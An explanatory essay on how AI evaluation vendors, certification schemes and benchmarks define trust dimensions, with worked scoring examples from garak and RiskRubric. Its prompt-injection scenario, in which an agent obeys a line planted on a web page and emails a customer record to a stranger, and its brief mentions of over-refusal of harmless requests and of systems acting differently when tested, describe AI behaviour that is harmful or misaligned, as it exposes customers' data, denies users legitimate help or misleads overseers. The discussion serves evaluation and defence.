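# How commercial evaluation taxonomies shape what counts as a trustworthy AI system

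## Who tests AI systems and what their reports claim

Commercial AI evaluation is the business of testing AI systems for paying customers. Evaluation vendors sell these tests or the software for running them. A vendor sends an AI system many probes (test inputs that might provoke a failure) and reports the results under a few headings, commonly reliability, security and safety. Each heading is a trust dimension. The vendor's taxonomy is the full set of headings and the rule for what goes under each, and a trust score is a number or grade that combines several dimensions. In the related business of certification, an assessor checks an AI product, or the company behind it, against a written list of requirements and issues a certificate stating that it meets them.

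### A score and a certificate

Suppose a retailer wants an AI agent to answer its customers' emails. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model both to write text and to take actions, such as looking up an order or changing an account. The seller sends the retailer a score and a certificate. Both kinds of document exist, and it helps to look at a real example of each.

In *How Vijil built a trust layer for my first AI agent* (2025), Joel Hans, head of content at the networking company ngrok, describes testing a small agent he had built to read recent changes to a code base and explain their value to users. Vijil, an evaluation vendor, sent the agent probes that ranged from a question about the capital of France to a request to analyse a confidential board-meeting transcript. The agent scored 97.56 for security alone. Hans thought this was suspiciously good, read the logs and found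 that the agent had been ignoring every probe and sending only its default prompt to the language model. He fixed the bug, ran the tests again and got 95.51.

Hans gives one score before the fix and one after, so some of the two-point drop may be chance. The first score, 97.56, is the more informative one. It is not absurd, because an agent that ignores whatever strangers type is, in a sense, hard to attack. But a buyer would misread it, and a buyer who receives only the number has no logs to check.

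As for who was behind the score, the developer of the agent ran the evaluation, using software from a company whose customers are mostly developers. Vijil, in *Vijil emerges from stealth*, its 2024 launch announcement, offered the product to AI teams as a subscription. (ngrok's software is also part of Vijil's package, so Hans had some reason to be kind. That makes the admission about the 97.56 more believable, if anything.)

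Intercom, the software company behind the customer service agent Fin, is listed in a public registry where buyers can look up a supplier's security paperwork. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* includes an entry dated 11 January 2026 for AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents owned by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to Fin's glossary page *AIUC-1 Certification*, such a certificate typically covers specific products rather than the whole company. It lasts 12 months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months, and comes with an audit report and a badge for the seller's website or sales material.

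Only AIUC can issue the AIUC-1 certificate. It also runs the technical tests, while an audit firm collects evidence about the seller's policies and controls and writes the report. Schellman (2026), an audit firm, described this division of work when it joined the scheme. The seller picks the audit firm. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares the commercial arrangement with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them.

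Intercom has given two accounts of what the certificate establishes, and the one in the glossary is the better guide. In its announcement, Intercom told customers that they now had "independent validation that Intercom's AI systems are safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". In the glossary, Fin says that AIUC-1 does not guarantee that an agent is safe and calls the certification a point-in-time assessment. It advises buyers to ask for the report as well as the badge, and to check which version of the standard the assessors used, since AIUC revises it every quarter.

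### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

People in the field use the terms for testing AI systems loosely. The Center for Democracy & Technology complained in *Assessing AI* (2025) that auditing, red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), evaluation and assurance had become near-synonyms and risked losing their meaning. The older trade of checking manufactured goods has a stricter vocabulary, which two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, maintain in *Conformity assessment* (2020).

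Conformity assessment is the umbrella term for demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, person, organisation or claim. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, and the definition does not require it to be sensible.

Testing means following a procedure to determine one or more characteristics of an object. A test needs no pass mark, and Hans's 97.56 is only a test result. In an audit, the auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements that must be defined before the audit starts. Attestation means issuing a formal statement, after a review and a decision, that the object has met the requirements. ISO/IEC adds that such a statement is not in itself a legal guarantee.

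The remaining terms depend on who does the work.

- A first party provides the object, or is the object. If the seller hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work, the result is still a first-party assessment.
- A second party has a user's interest in the object. The retailer's own engineers would be second-party assessors if they attacked the agent before buying it.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

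A first-party attestation is a declaration. A third-party attestation is a certification, or an accreditation if it concerns an assessor. An accreditation is a formal finding that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of work.

These definitions do not cover payment. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, so an assessor can take the seller's fee and remain a third party. The standard treats impartiality as a separate property, which a buyer has to judge from the arrangement. A score from a vendor's software does not fit neatly into this scheme. Vijil wrote the probes, but Hans decided when to run them, what to connect and whether to publish, so for a buyer's purposes this is first-party testing done with Vijil's software.

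Intercom's registry page shows how easily documents of different standing end up side by side.

| Document | What it covers | Who stands behind it | Nearest ISO/IEC term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two questionnaires (July 2026) | Intercom's answers about its cloud and AI security controls | Intercom | First-party declaration |
| ISO/IEC 42001 entry (July 2026) | How the company manages AI, as an organisation | A certification firm | Certification |
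| AIUC-1 entry (January 2026) | Safeguards and controls around a specific AI product | AIUC, with an audit firm | Certification |
| A security score like Hans's, for comparison | One agent's responses to one vendor's probes | The developer, with the vendor's software | Testing, with no attestation |

Even a careful reader can misunderstand a claim of accreditation. In most established schemes, a national body such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States grants accreditation. BSI, a British certification firm, holds accreditation from three such bodies to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman has ANAB accreditation for the same standard. Schellman also called itself the first "accredited" auditor for AIUC-1 in the headline of its announcement, but used "authorized" in the text. Zeltser points out that this second recognition comes from AIUC itself. "Accredited" is still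 an acceptable term, because ISO/IEC allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from either a government or a scheme owner (the body that develops and maintains a scheme's rules). But a hurried buyer could easily conclude that ANAB accredited Schellman for both.

### The kinds of assessor

Software vendors such as Vijil sell automated tests. At its launch, Vijil advertised results within minutes and more than 200,000 prompts, a speed and scale no human team could match.

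Scheme owners write the requirements and control the use of the certificate. AIUC is an unusual scheme owner because it set out to build insurance, audit and certification for AI agents together (Fortune, 2025).

Accounting and certification firms supply the auditors. Most of these auditors have a background in financial audit, information security or product standards, and they check documents and controls. Sensiba, another audit firm in the AIUC-1 scheme, compiles the evidence, evaluates it against the requirements and sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

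Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research study frontier systems, the AI systems at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. They focus more on whether a model has dangerous abilities or deceives the people who oversee it than on whether a product suits a retailer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends outside assessment from the models to the safety and security practices of the companies that build them.

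Government institutes do related work with public money. The best-known is the UK's AI Security Institute, whose remit, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), is the security risks of advanced AI and not assurance across the whole industry. (Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone has checked.)

The UK government counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which had a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small share. The government also called the quality of what they sell "currently unclear". Some certifications for competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

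### The argument about categories

The retailer now knows who issued each document, but it still has to decide whether what the assessor means by "security" or "safety" covers what it cares about. There is a five-step argument that the headings themselves influence this decision considerably without the retailer noticing.

1. A tester must choose categories, and the evidence does not dictate the choice. In 2024 Vijil scored performance, reliability, security and safety. The following year Hans described three core aspects, without performance. RiskRubric, a service that gives AI models letter grades, uses six "security-centric pillars", as its makers explained through the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC-1 also has six headings, two of which are accountability and society. An experiment can show how often an agent invents a refund policy. It cannot show whether that failure belongs under reliability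 or safety, or whether accountability deserves a heading.

2. The choice changes which systems look trustworthy. In Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, an academic framework for evaluating agents, overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and safety stays out of the total because it is a different kind of quantity. That is a reasonable decision with consequences. Imagine one agent with 0.9 on all three and 0.3 on safety, and another with 0.8 on everything. The first agent wins, 0.9 to 0.8, but if safety counted as a fourth equal part it would lose, 0.75 to 0.8.

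3. Buyers, insurers and lawmakers come to rely on categories that they did not choose. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association, describes investors who require assurance evidence, insurers who weigh it in coverage decisions and procurement teams who are starting to treat AI governance as a contractual duty. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in its registry could display an AIUC-1 trustmark. American lawmakers, Whitford (2026) reported in August, were proposing third-party auditors for advanced models. This step needs a qualification, though. More than 60 security leaders from large companies sit in the consortium around AIUC-1, and Intercom, a seller, calls itself a founding technical contributor. Some of the people who rely on the categories did help to choose them. A small retailer did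 not, and neither did its customers.

4. What falls outside the categories gets less attention. This is mainly a prediction about incentives: a seller with a limited budget will fix what lowers the score. Hans came away from the tests planning stricter input checks, firmer boundaries and the removal of secrets from the data sent to the language model. Those are sensible repairs, and they are also repairs to the things that Vijil had probed. One developer's to-do list is thin evidence, of course.

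5. For frontier systems the gap between the heading and the property is large enough to mislead. Leaked data and invented policies are familiar failures, and a tester can write probes for them. It is much harder to write a probe for a failure that nobody has seen yet, or for a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. AIUC-1 does cover catastrophic misuse, under its society heading, but Zeltser notes that for some controls under safety and society, documents alone can satisfy the requirement. Outside assessors also often lack insight into how developers build their systems, according to the UK government.

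Many people in the industry would accept the first two steps and see no problem, since every system of measurement involves choices and these were hardly arbitrary. AIUC-1 draws on existing frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10, which list attacks and weaknesses that security specialists already worry about, and the buyers in its consortium added their own concerns. On this view, the headings only record what experts and buyers already cared about. AIUC also changes its headings every quarter.

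Defenders can also argue that the realistic alternative is worse. Vijil argued that before products like its own, AI teams relied on consultants who could not keep up, public benchmarks whose questions had leaked into training data, or "vibe checks". That is a sales pitch, but Hans's experience partly supports it. Although the score was misleading, the explanations in Vijil's report led Hans to check the logs, where the bug showed up. Even Zeltser, who has serious doubts about how AIUC-1 is set up, tells buyers to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and expects new certifications to earn credibility through repeated scrutiny.

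The UK government considered certifying the methods that AI assurance firms use, but decided that the market was not yet mature enough. Standard methods could make services more consistent and give customers a clearer idea of what they were buying. But best practice was still emerging, and a certificate might imply a consensus that did not exist. The government put its near-term effort into professional standards for assessors instead.

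Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what buyers would do without the shared scheme. If the retailer would have bought the agent based on a sales demonstration, even a flawed certificate is an improvement. But if the certificate's "security" heading leads its engineers to skip a week they would have spent attacking the agent with the retailer's own customers in mind, the retailer may well end up knowing less.

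## Trust dimensions: where the categories come from and how they differ

The retailer needs to know what the headings should measure together before it can judge whether a "security" heading covers its concerns. Vendors usually call the overall quality being measured "trust", a word people use for an attitude, a property and a decision.

### Trust, trustworthiness and delegation

Trust is an attitude, in this case the retailer's attitude toward the agent. *Why Vulnerability Matters for Trust in Organizations* (Mitch Daniels School of Management, 2026) describes trust as something that lets people act despite uncertainty and always involves vulnerability. If the agent could not hurt the retailer, the retailer would not need to trust it.

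Trustworthiness is whatever property of an agent would justify trusting it. People often misplace both trust and distrust. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), an essay in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, argues that personal AI assistants rest on a "dangerous assumption" that people can trust systems nobody has made trustworthy. Plenty of people do trust their assistants, but the essay's objection is that they have no good reason to, because the assistants work from partial context and have no mechanism for correcting sources of error.

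The decision to delegate depends partly on how much harm mistakes would do. The retailer can sensibly hand its emails to an agent with known faults if those faults do little harm, or refuse a much better agent if a single mistake would ruin the business.

Vin Sharma, Vijil's founder and chief executive, defines trust by linking the attitude to the decision to delegate. He told ngrok, "We expect the reward of delegation to exceed the risk of betrayal." The reward is an agent that does exactly what it should and nothing more, and the risk is that it goes rogue under "noisy, nosy, or nasty conditions".

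Sharma gives no formula, but the simplest reading is that the retailer should delegate when

R > p × L

where R is the gain per email, p is the chance that the agent betrays the retailer on that email, and L is the loss if it does. On this reading p is a crude stand-in for (un)trustworthiness, the retailer's belief about p is its trust, and the inequality is the decision. A test score can improve the belief about p. It does not help with R at all, and helps with L only if the tests cover how far the damage spreads.

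The formula doesn't specify whose gains and losses to count. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent saves the retailer £2 per email and that one email in 5,000 leaks a customer's record to a stranger. If each leak costs the retailer £2,000, the expected loss is 40p per email and delegation looks worthwhile. If each leak also costs the customer £9,000 in fraud, that adds £1.80 per email. The total expected loss is then £2.20, which exceeds the saving, even though the agent is equally trustworthy in both calculations.

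Sharma seems to have the retailer's interests in mind. *Building Evidence Based Trust for AI Agents With Vijil* (2026), the Tech Talks Daily podcast's summary of an interview with him, says the deeper question about an agent is whether it will stay loyal to "the person or business delegating the task", and that the business owner should receive proof that the agent will serve the organisation's interests. Similarly, the analyst firm Intellyx reports in *Vijil* (2026) that the platform estimates a "Time to Trust" for each new agent from the customer organisation's policy goals. Vijil's safety heading covers risk to users, so it includes the retailer's own customers as people the agent should avoid harming, but their losses need not count when the retailer decides whether to use an agent at all.

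"Loyalty" is also ambiguous, since an agent can be loyal to different people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* also describes a project to test agents for loyalty, in partnership with Consumer Reports, an organisation that works for buyers. A retailer's agent that talks a customer out of a refund might pass a test of loyalty to the retailer but fail a test of loyalty to the customer.

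Sharma points out that you may trust a gardener with your lawn without wanting the same person to babysit your child. If trust is specific to a job, you can infer little about one job from a score on another, which counts against his own industry's habit of publishing a single number.

Some products with "trust" in their names measure the agent's behaviour even less directly. The data company Collibra sells an *AI trust score* that combines governance records, such as how complete the documentation is and what risk class someone has assigned. An agent that leaks customer data could therefore score well if its owners kept good records.

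### The public lists

In April 2019 an expert group that the European Commission had appointed published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The second requirement covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reproducibility, which later schemes divide among several headings.

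The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in January 2023. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. This list overlaps heavily with the European one, which is weak evidence of copying because both groups were summarising the same debate. The differences are more informative. NIST gives security its own heading and has none for human oversight or the environment.

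Neither list came with a test, so Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, tried to supply one in a catalogue of more than 160 pages, published first in German in 2021 and then in English. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) uses six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It adapts these from the European group's requirements and credits the group in a footnote.

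The catalogue splits the European group's requirement of technical robustness and safety into two dimensions, one for reliability and one for safety and security. Auditability, which the European group had put under accountability, became a risk area within transparency. Neither accountability nor societal and environmental well-being has its own dimension. Well-being was probably left out because the catalogue takes a mainly product-oriented approach, and an assessor looking at one product can't easily examine its effect on society. A rival German framework from the AI Ethics Impact Group, which Poretschkin and colleagues discuss, did keep both accountability and sustainability.

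Within each dimension, the assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives (measurable ones where possible), and lists what the developer has done to meet them. The assessor then argues that the developer has met the objectives, and must address any conflicts between dimensions. For example, publishing a model's technical settings makes it more transparent but also gives attackers information they can use. Five of the six dimensions include a risk area called "control of dynamics", because an AI application can change after the assessment.

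Poretschkin and colleagues also insist that the requirements depend on the use. Software that sorts job applications needs a different assessment from software that looks for dents in car bodies. Sharma's gardener example illustrates the same dependence on use.

### The benchmarks

Academic researchers started instead from language models that answered questions, and they wanted tests that would run on all of them. DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark for OpenAI's GPT models, had eight perspectives, which Starlog lists as toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to adversarial demonstrations, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. Three of the eight concern robustness to inputs altered to cause mistakes, inputs unlike the training data, and misleading examples in the prompt. None of the eight is called "safety" or "security".

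*TRUSTLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, text dated March 2024) draws on a review of 600 papers to identify eight aspects of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. It tests 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets. Transparency and accountability each get a chapter of discussion but no tests. The six benchmark dimensions therefore reflect what the team built tests for, and their selection is no reason to think that the other two aspects matter less.

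Sun and colleagues define trustworthiness through a list, saying that a trustworthy language model must appropriately reflect characteristics "such as" the eight. This gives testers characteristics to check, but no way to find out whether a ninth is missing. They acknowledge the difficulty, saying that no universally accepted set of criteria exists.

TrustLLM also left usefulness out of its list, but found that models that were better at ordinary language tasks tended to be more trustworthy. Meta's Llama 2 was among the exceptions because it treated some harmless requests as harmful and refused to answer. The models tested are now outdated, but whether competence belongs inside trustworthiness is still an open question, and vendors answer it differently.

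*TRUSTEVAL* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later toolkit, explicitly bases its dimensions on TrustLLM and one other paper. It keeps TrustLLM's six tested dimensions, shortens "machine ethics" to "ethics" and adds a seventh, "advanced AI risks". Reusing headings that already have datasets attached saves a lot of work.

### The products

When Vijil launched in 2024, it gave two accounts of where its tests came from. It said that it had worked "from first principles" and that it had spent most of two years searching research preprints and academic benchmarks. The only public benchmark it named was MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

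Vijil's list of tests closely resembles DecodingTrust's. Vijil tested for profanity and hateful speech (toxicity), stereotypes, adversarial robustness, robustness under out-of-distribution inputs, disclosure of personal information (privacy), ethical behaviour and fairness. These correspond to seven of DecodingTrust's eight perspectives, two of them in nearly the same technical terms. But the resemblance doesn't establish that Vijil drew on DecodingTrust, since its announcement did not credit the paper and anyone who read the same preprints might have assembled the same list.

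The headings above those tests may come from older engineering practice. Engineers of aircraft and railway systems had long treated reliability, safety and security as separate concerns. Sharma likes to compare agents to bridges, for which engineers calculate loads and failure conditions, but that comparison doesn't prove where the headings came from.

By the time ngrok's Hans ran his tests, Vijil had dropped its performance heading. He describes the remaining three like this:

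- Reliability: whether the agent performs correctly under normal and abnormal conditions.
- Security: whether it withstands adversarial and hostile attacks.
- Safety: whether it minimises risk to users and systems when it fails.

Vijil seems to have moved performance into reliability, since the definition of reliability now includes performing correctly. This differs from TrustLLM, which kept usefulness separate. By July 2026, Vijil was selling the tests as Diamond, which returns a trust score across the same three headings, according to the *Vijil* entry in API Evangelist's software directory.

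The boundaries between the three may have shifted too. In the Tech Talks Daily summary, security means keeping integrity under "hostile or noisy" conditions. A garbled email from an honest customer is noisy but not hostile, so it could count as a security matter under the 2026 wording when it would have been a reliability matter under the 2025 wording. The difference may only reflect a podcast host's loose paraphrase, but a buyer comparing a 2025 score with a 2026 score would want to know whether the categories had changed.

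RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's rating service, began with six pillars. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) traces the idea to conversations with security teams and the executives who lead them, and describes each pillar in one line. The transparency pillar covers published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms, and the reliability pillar tests repeatability. Security covers attempts to hijack the model or make it run hostile code. Privacy covers whether the model leaks training data and whether it will ask for personal data. Safety covers harmful-content filters, and reputation covers the model's history and its improvement over time.

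The reputation pillar lasted less than a year. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced a second version, planned for the third quarter of 2026, that replaces it with "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its scope. Catteddu wrote that the old pillar "conflated vendor track record with model behavior". That criticism is fair, but it would also apply to the transparency pillar, which is based on what a developer has published. That pillar remains, with a slightly larger weight.

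The new version also rates AI agents and MCP servers (programs that connect AI systems to outside tools and data), while the old one rated only models. This better explains the change, because a model that only writes text has little agency to exceed.

"Excessive agency" was already the name of a risk in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of dangers in language-model applications, according to TrustAtlas' *LLM06* page. There it refers to agents with tools or permissions broader than they need. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) says that the scoring applies NIST and OWASP frameworks. Because the names are identical, RiskRubric very likely took this pillar from OWASP, although neither Catteddu's announcement nor the summary of the methodology credits OWASP with it.

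Companies that sell the tests helped to write the new version. Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reports that the chief executive of Tumeryk, an official scoring provider, co-authored the new version's concept paper. PointGuard AI, another provider, has been testing more than 20,000 MCP servers and worked on how the pillars apply to them. This arrangement has some merit because people who run tests know which definitions a test can use, but they also have an interest in definitions that their own software can already handle.

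Documents support only some of the links in the account that public bodies write principles, academics turn them into benchmarks and startups sell the benchmarks. They show that Fraunhofer adapted the European list, TrustEval took over TrustLLM's, and RiskRubric applies NIST and OWASP. The evidence linking academic benchmarks to Vijil is a general acknowledgement and a strong resemblance.

### The schemes side by side

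The table also includes two schemes, AIUC-1 and SOC 2, that buyers will often see alongside these. SOC 2 is an audit report on how a service company controls its systems and data.

| Scheme | Headings | What it merges or splits | No heading for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU expert group (2019) | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | Merges reliability, security and safety | Security or reliability alone |
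| NIST (2023) | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair | Merges accountability with transparency; splits off explainability | Human oversight; environment |
| Fraunhofer (2021) | Fairness; autonomy and control; transparency; reliability; safety and security; data protection | Merges safety with security; puts auditability in transparency | Accountability; society and environment |
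| DecodingTrust (2023) | Toxicity; stereotype bias; three kinds of robustness; privacy; machine ethics; fairness | Splits robustness in three | Security; transparency; accountability; human oversight |
| TrustLLM (2024) | Truthfulness; safety; fairness; robustness; privacy; machine ethics | Puts jailbreaks, toxicity and misuse in safety | Security; human oversight; transparency and accountability (discussed, not tested) |
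| Vijil (2025) | Reliability; security; safety | Apparently merges performance into reliability | Fairness; privacy; transparency; accountability |
| RiskRubric (2026 version) | Transparency; reliability; security; privacy; safety; excessive agency | Splits limits on an agent's actions from security | Fairness; accountability |
| AIUC-1 | Data and privacy; security; safety; reliability; accountability; society | Merges data with privacy | Fairness; transparency |
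| SOC 2 | Security; availability; processing integrity; confidentiality; privacy | Splits confidentiality from privacy | Fairness; safety; transparency |

Every public and academic scheme here has a heading for fairness, but none of the four schemes that companies sell or display does. Those four commercial schemes all have a heading for security, whereas the European group made security part of a larger requirement and the two academic benchmarks do not list it by name.

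The categories most likely differ because they were written for different audiences. RiskRubric's security-centric pillars responded to Sima's security executives, who asked whether they could trust a model "for my data and my customers". The European group was writing for citizens, including those an AI system might turn down for a loan.

Vijil's 2024 list included fairness, bias and stereotypes. These no longer have their own headings, though the tests for them may well survive under the three headings. A retailer who reads only the headings can't tell whether an agent's bias would lower its safety score, its reliability score, or no score at all.

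### Three meanings of "safety"

Schemes may use the same heading to cover different things. NIST uses "safe" in the traditional engineering sense of not endangering life, health, property or the environment. Three definitions written for language models and agents show how much the word's meaning has changed.

In ngrok's account, Vijil assesses safety by asking, "When it fails, does it minimize risk to users and systems?", which concerns how much damage a failure does. RiskRubric's original description, from Sima, is "We evaluate harmful-content filters with structured adversarial prompts", which concerns what the model will write when someone tries to make it misbehave. The survey *Trustworthy LLMs*, as summarized by the MIT AI Risk Repository, defines safety as "avoiding harmful and illegal output". This is similar to RiskRubric's definition, but the survey's subcategories include privacy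 violation, for which RiskRubric has a separate pillar.

Suppose the retailer's agent politely refunds £4,000 on a £40 kettle. This is a safety failure under Vijil's definition, because nothing contained the damage, but not under RiskRubric's original definition, because no filter let anything offensive through. In the survey's taxonomy, it would probably also fall outside safety, perhaps under reliability. If the agent instead only swears at a customer, RiskRubric's original definition is the most likely of the three to count that as a safety failure. Whether Vijil's definition covers it is debatable, and none of the survey's safety subcategories covers rude language.

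The safety tests in TrustLLM, by Sun and colleagues, include one for "exaggerated safety", where a model refuses harmless requests. None of the three definitions mentions this problem. An agent that refuses everything would lose marks for safety on TrustLLM, but it would pass a test that checks only whether harmful content gets past the filter.

"Reliability" also has more than one meaning. Vijil's definition requires the agent to be right. RiskRubric's original test measured whether a model's output varied between runs, so an agent that quoted the same wrong returns policy every time would look reliable.

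### Where to file a stolen customer record

Suppose the agent opens a supplier's web page to check a delivery date. Somebody has planted a line in the page instructing any AI agent that reads it to email the latest customer's record to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction, when it should have treated the text only as information. Security specialists call this a prompt injection.

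The theft worked because the agent followed orders from a stranger's page, could open customer records, and could send email to any address. If any one of these had been missing, the attack would have failed. This is a problem for a taxonomy because each of the three naturally belongs under a different heading.

Few of the schemes rule on this exact case, but their published headings point to the following places:

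- The European group's list puts the attack under technical robustness and safety, and the lost record under privacy and data governance. Human oversight has a claim too, since nobody approved the email.
- NIST's list points to "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced".
- Fraunhofer's assessor can record it under safety and security, under data protection, and perhaps under autonomy and control. The assessor then has to reconcile the findings in a final assessment across dimensions.
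- DecodingTrust and TrustLLM have no good place for it. Privacy and robustness come closest, but none of TrustLLM's test chapters deals with an agent that reads a web page and then acts on it.
- Vijil's definitions put it under security, because the conditions were hostile, and arguably also under safety, because the damage spread.
- RiskRubric's first version named prompt injection under security. Its privacy tests looked for leaked training data, and a live customer record is something else.
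- RiskRubric's second version has three candidates: security, privacy and excessive agency. PointGuard AI lists privilege abuse and authorisation failures under the last of these, and both descriptions fit.

The choice changes the score. Suppose an agent has 90 on all six RiskRubric pillars, and this failure takes 30 points off each pillar it counts under. In the new version, Catteddu gives security a weight of 20% and the other five pillars 16% each. With a simple weighted average, the total falls to 84 if the failure counts only under security, 85.2 if it counts only under privacy or only under excessive agency, and 74.4 if it counts under all three. Under the old weights, where security made up 25% of the score, counting the failure only under security would have left 82.5.

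An assessor could defend any of these totals. Counting the failure once avoids punishing the agent three times for one email. Counting it three times reflects the fact that three separate protections were missing, and that each would matter again in a different attack. (The example also assumes that every pillar loses the same 30 points, which in practice depends on how many other probes share the pillar.)

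The heading also suggests who should fix the problem. A security finding goes to the security team, who will probably add a filter that looks for planted instructions. Vijil, which sells such a filter called Dome, began its advice to Hans with guardrails and a firmer system prompt. A privacy finding goes to whoever decides which records the agent may open. A finding of excessive agency goes to the product team that let the agent email anyone.

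The permission fixes look stronger here. A filter has to recognise every new wording of the attack, while an agent that can email only the customer it is serving cannot send the record to a stranger, whatever the web page contains. Sharma would probably agree. For high-risk systems, according to the Tech Talks Daily summary, he advises prohibiting every action that the policy does not explicitly permit, and he recommends giving agents the least access they need. But that advice applies to all three of Vijil's headings. A retailer that gets a lower "security" score and forwards it to the security team may get a better filter, while the agent keeps its permission to email anyone.

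## From single tests to one trust score

To score an agent's resistance to planted instructions, a program has to send the agent one, detect whether the agent obeyed it and factor the result into a score. NVIDIA maintains a free scanner, garak, that does all three, and its documentation and code are public. It has more than 190 probes for language models and the applications around them. Commercial products seem to follow much the same sequence, but their makers publish only parts of it.

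### One test, step by step

Suppose one of garak's prompt-injection probes sends the retailer's agent a delivery notice containing a hidden instruction. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt because a language model may answer differently each time.

Anyone can read garak's probes, including a developer who wants to train a model to pass them. That gives vendors a decent reason to keep their own private. Hans's article for ngrok describes Vijil's datasets as proprietary, though customers can define their own tests. Another vendor, NeuralTrust, publishes a catalogue, *Overview*, that sorts probes into eight categories and describes many of them in one line. But the documentation had fallen behind the software when NeuralTrust (2026), in its *TrustTest documentation gap analysis*, counted 39 kinds of single-message prompt injection in the product and 18 in the documentation.

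garak reaches the agent through a connector, which garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* calls a generator. The tester decides whether to connect only the language model or the whole application with its filters and tools, and a result for one says little about the other. Hans's bug sat at this point in the chain, since his agent discarded every probe before the language model saw it. The vendor can't tell a buyer much about this step because the customer makes the connection. The retailer would have to ask the seller.

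A detector then checks the replies for one kind of failure, in this case signs that the agent obeyed the hidden instruction. In garak, each probe lists the detectors that should score its replies. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or higher counts by default as a "hit", or successful attack. Somebody had to choose that cut-off, and detectors make mistakes.

Buyers have reason to ask what kind of detector a vendor uses. *Trust score*, a glossary entry from the vendor Future AGI, warns against relying only on language models as judges, because they share biases. Vijil's customers can apparently retrieve individual results, since API Evangelist lists software interfaces for doing so, but a retailer that receives only the seller's score depends on the seller to share those results.

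garak next calculates a failure rate for each pair of probe and detector. Suppose the probe has 100 prompts, and for every prompt the agent obeys the hidden instruction in one reply out of five. The pooled failure rate is 20%. But an attacker can try again, so garak's *Reporting* also describes a measure called hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. If a prompt got n replies and c of them were hits, then

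hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. The same 500 replies can therefore support a headline failure rate of 20% or 100%, depending on how persistent an attacker the tester has in mind.

garak then grades the pass rate twice, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One grade is absolute, with boundaries that the developers set from experience. The other compares the agent with a reference set of other models:

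Z = (p − μ) / σ

Here p is the agent's pass rate, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference models' pass rates. garak's *Calibration* notes that a result can be great in relative terms but low in absolute terms when every model does badly.

The headings first come in at this stage. garak tags each probe with risks from several public lists, so a user can group results by OWASP's list instead of garak's own modules by setting one option. When garak combines grades within a group, it takes the lowest grade "to avoid obscuring important failures".

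### garak's single number

For a long time garak had no overall score. In *reporting*, the code proposal that added one, leondz (2025) explained that developers needed a deep understanding of every probe to tell whether a model was good or bad, and had no easy way to compare one version with the next.

The resulting score uses only the two most important tiers of probes. For each probe and detector, garak keeps the lower of the absolute and relative grades. It takes the harmonic mean of these grades within each tier, then gives the first tier double weight:

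T = (2H₁ + H₂) / 3, where H = n / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/gₙ)

The harmonic mean gives low grades extra influence. Suppose the first tier contains grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and every grade in the second tier is 4. An ordinary average would put the first tier at 4, but the harmonic mean puts it at 2.5, which lowers the final score from 4.0 to 3.0.

The formula is still sensitive to the number of probes. If the developers add four more first-tier probes and the agent gets a 5 on each, the score rises from 3.0 to 3.6, even though the agent fails the same test just as badly. leondz acknowledged this problem in the proposal, writing that the score should balance groups of similar components rather than count pairs of probes and detectors.

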